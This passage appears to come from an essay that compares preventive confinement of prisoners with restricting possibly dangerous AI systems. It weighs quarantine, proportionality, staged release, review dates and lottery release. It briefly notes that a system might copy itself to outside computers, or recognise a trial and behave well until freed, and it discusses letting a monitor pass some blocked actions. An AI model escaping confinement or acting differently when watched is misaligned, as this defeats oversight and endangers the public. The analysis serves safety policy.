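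The usual counterexample to this argument is quarantine. Suppose 2% of the people exposed to a deadly disease are infected, and a state keeps everyone exposed at home for ten days. Of every 100 people it confines, 98 are false positives, yet most people would accept the policy. Monahan quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Gostin, who compares civil commitment to quarantine because both are meant to avert risk and benefit the person confined.

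Quarantine shows that a small probability can sometimes justify confining an innocent person, but it is a poor precedent for doing so indefinitely, because quarantine is short, which keeps *c* small, and the authorities soon learn who was infected. Neither is true of restricting an AI system with no end date and no way to learn whether it is dangerous.

Alexander and Simon's hearing procedure for suspended systems draws on quarantine law. They rely on the legal principle of proportionality, which requires the least restrictive measure adequate to the danger. They conclude that this principle would permit a reversible suspension based on a prediction, but might not permit deletion. If a system could not escape, they suggest letting it spend its quarantine in a virtual world of its choice.

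Proportionality adds to the formula a requirement that, even when *pH* exceeds *mw* + *b*, a developer must first look for a milder restriction that would remove enough of the danger. This seems a better way to respect a possible right than a fixed minimum probability of harm, which would force the release of a system with a 40% chance of killing millions. It is also easier to defend when *m* is 0.1, since there is then a 90% chance that the system has no right to violate, while the people it might harm certainly have rights.

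### Partial and staged release

Developers can reduce *H* by releasing a system in stages, first to a few users or with few permissions. Suppose the first stage provides only a tenth of the gains from full release, 10 units instead of 100, but limits the possible harm to 1,000. The threshold for that stage is 1%, and about 300 clean trials would meet it, compared with 30,000 for full release. The developer can also use evidence of how the system behaves in real use to decide on the next stage. Parole works similarly, if the authorities recall people in time.

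Evidence from an early stage covers only that stage's conditions. A wider release brings in new users, some of whom will try to misuse the system, so each stage needs its own estimate of *p* and *H*.

Releasing a system in stages is too dangerous when the first stage does little to limit the harm. A thousand users are too many if the system could help any one of them build a biological weapon. A system that could copy itself to outside computers might escape from a small trial as easily as from a large one. Staging also fails if the system can recognise the trial and behave well until it has more freedom. A developer also cannot publish a model's weights in stages.

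### Fixed review dates

A review forces someone to estimate *p* again and to ask whether continued confinement is still justified, though it doesn't reduce *H*. Each review decides only whether to confine the prisoner until the next one, so the board should compare the harm he might do in that time with the burden of confining him. The years he has already served don't justify another. A stored AI system doesn't change by itself, so reviewing it is worthwhile only if somebody has run new tests or developed better ones since the last review.

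Each review is also another chance to release a dangerous system by mistake. If each annual review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance of a wrongful release within 20 years is 64%. When the harm would be catastrophic, a review should therefore change the decision only if there is new evidence, not because a new panel reads the old evidence differently.

Setting a date to reconsider a case is much safer than setting a date for release. The expert group on IPP sentences proposed release dates for prisoners, with power to reconsider if new information emerged. That may be reasonable for people whose likely offences are limited and whom the police can find again, but it would be reckless for an AI system that might cause a catastrophe and whose *p* nobody has been able to estimate.

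### Releasing a random sample

A board could release a random sample of borderline cases to learn what the people it refuses would have done, which neither staging nor review reveals. For example, if 400 prisoners each have an estimated 20% risk of a violent offence, which is also the board's threshold, the board could choose 100 by lottery and release them under its usual supervision. If five commit a violent offence, the true rate in the group is probably between 2% and 11%, and the board has good reason to release the other 300. If 30 do, it has good reason to keep the other 300 in prison.

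The lottery should use borderline cases because release and detention have equal expected harm at the threshold. If the estimate is right, the experiment does no more harm on average than detaining everyone, and it gives the board information it could not otherwise get. The main objection is that some people may become victims of an experiment they never agreed to. Another is that chance should not decide who goes free, though it already does to some extent, since some cases go to strict officials and others to lenient ones.

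Releasing a sample to measure the failure rate is too dangerous when one failure would be intolerable, and it reveals little when failures are rare. To show that a group's risk of killing someone is below 1%, a board would need to release about 300 people without a single killing. This is even harder for AI systems, because copies of one model share its faults and count as a single case. To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to release some 30,000 different models without a failure, far more than exist.

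A developer could instead let through a random 1% of the actions that its monitors would block, then check whether they did any harm. This would show how often the monitors stop legitimate work. The monitor in the earlier example made about 10,570 interruptions in a million tasks, so the sample would contain about 106 tasks, of which about six would be serious misconduct. The developer could tolerate that if it could undo everything the model did, for instance by restoring files in a sealed workspace, but not if one of the six might be an attack on a hospital's computers.
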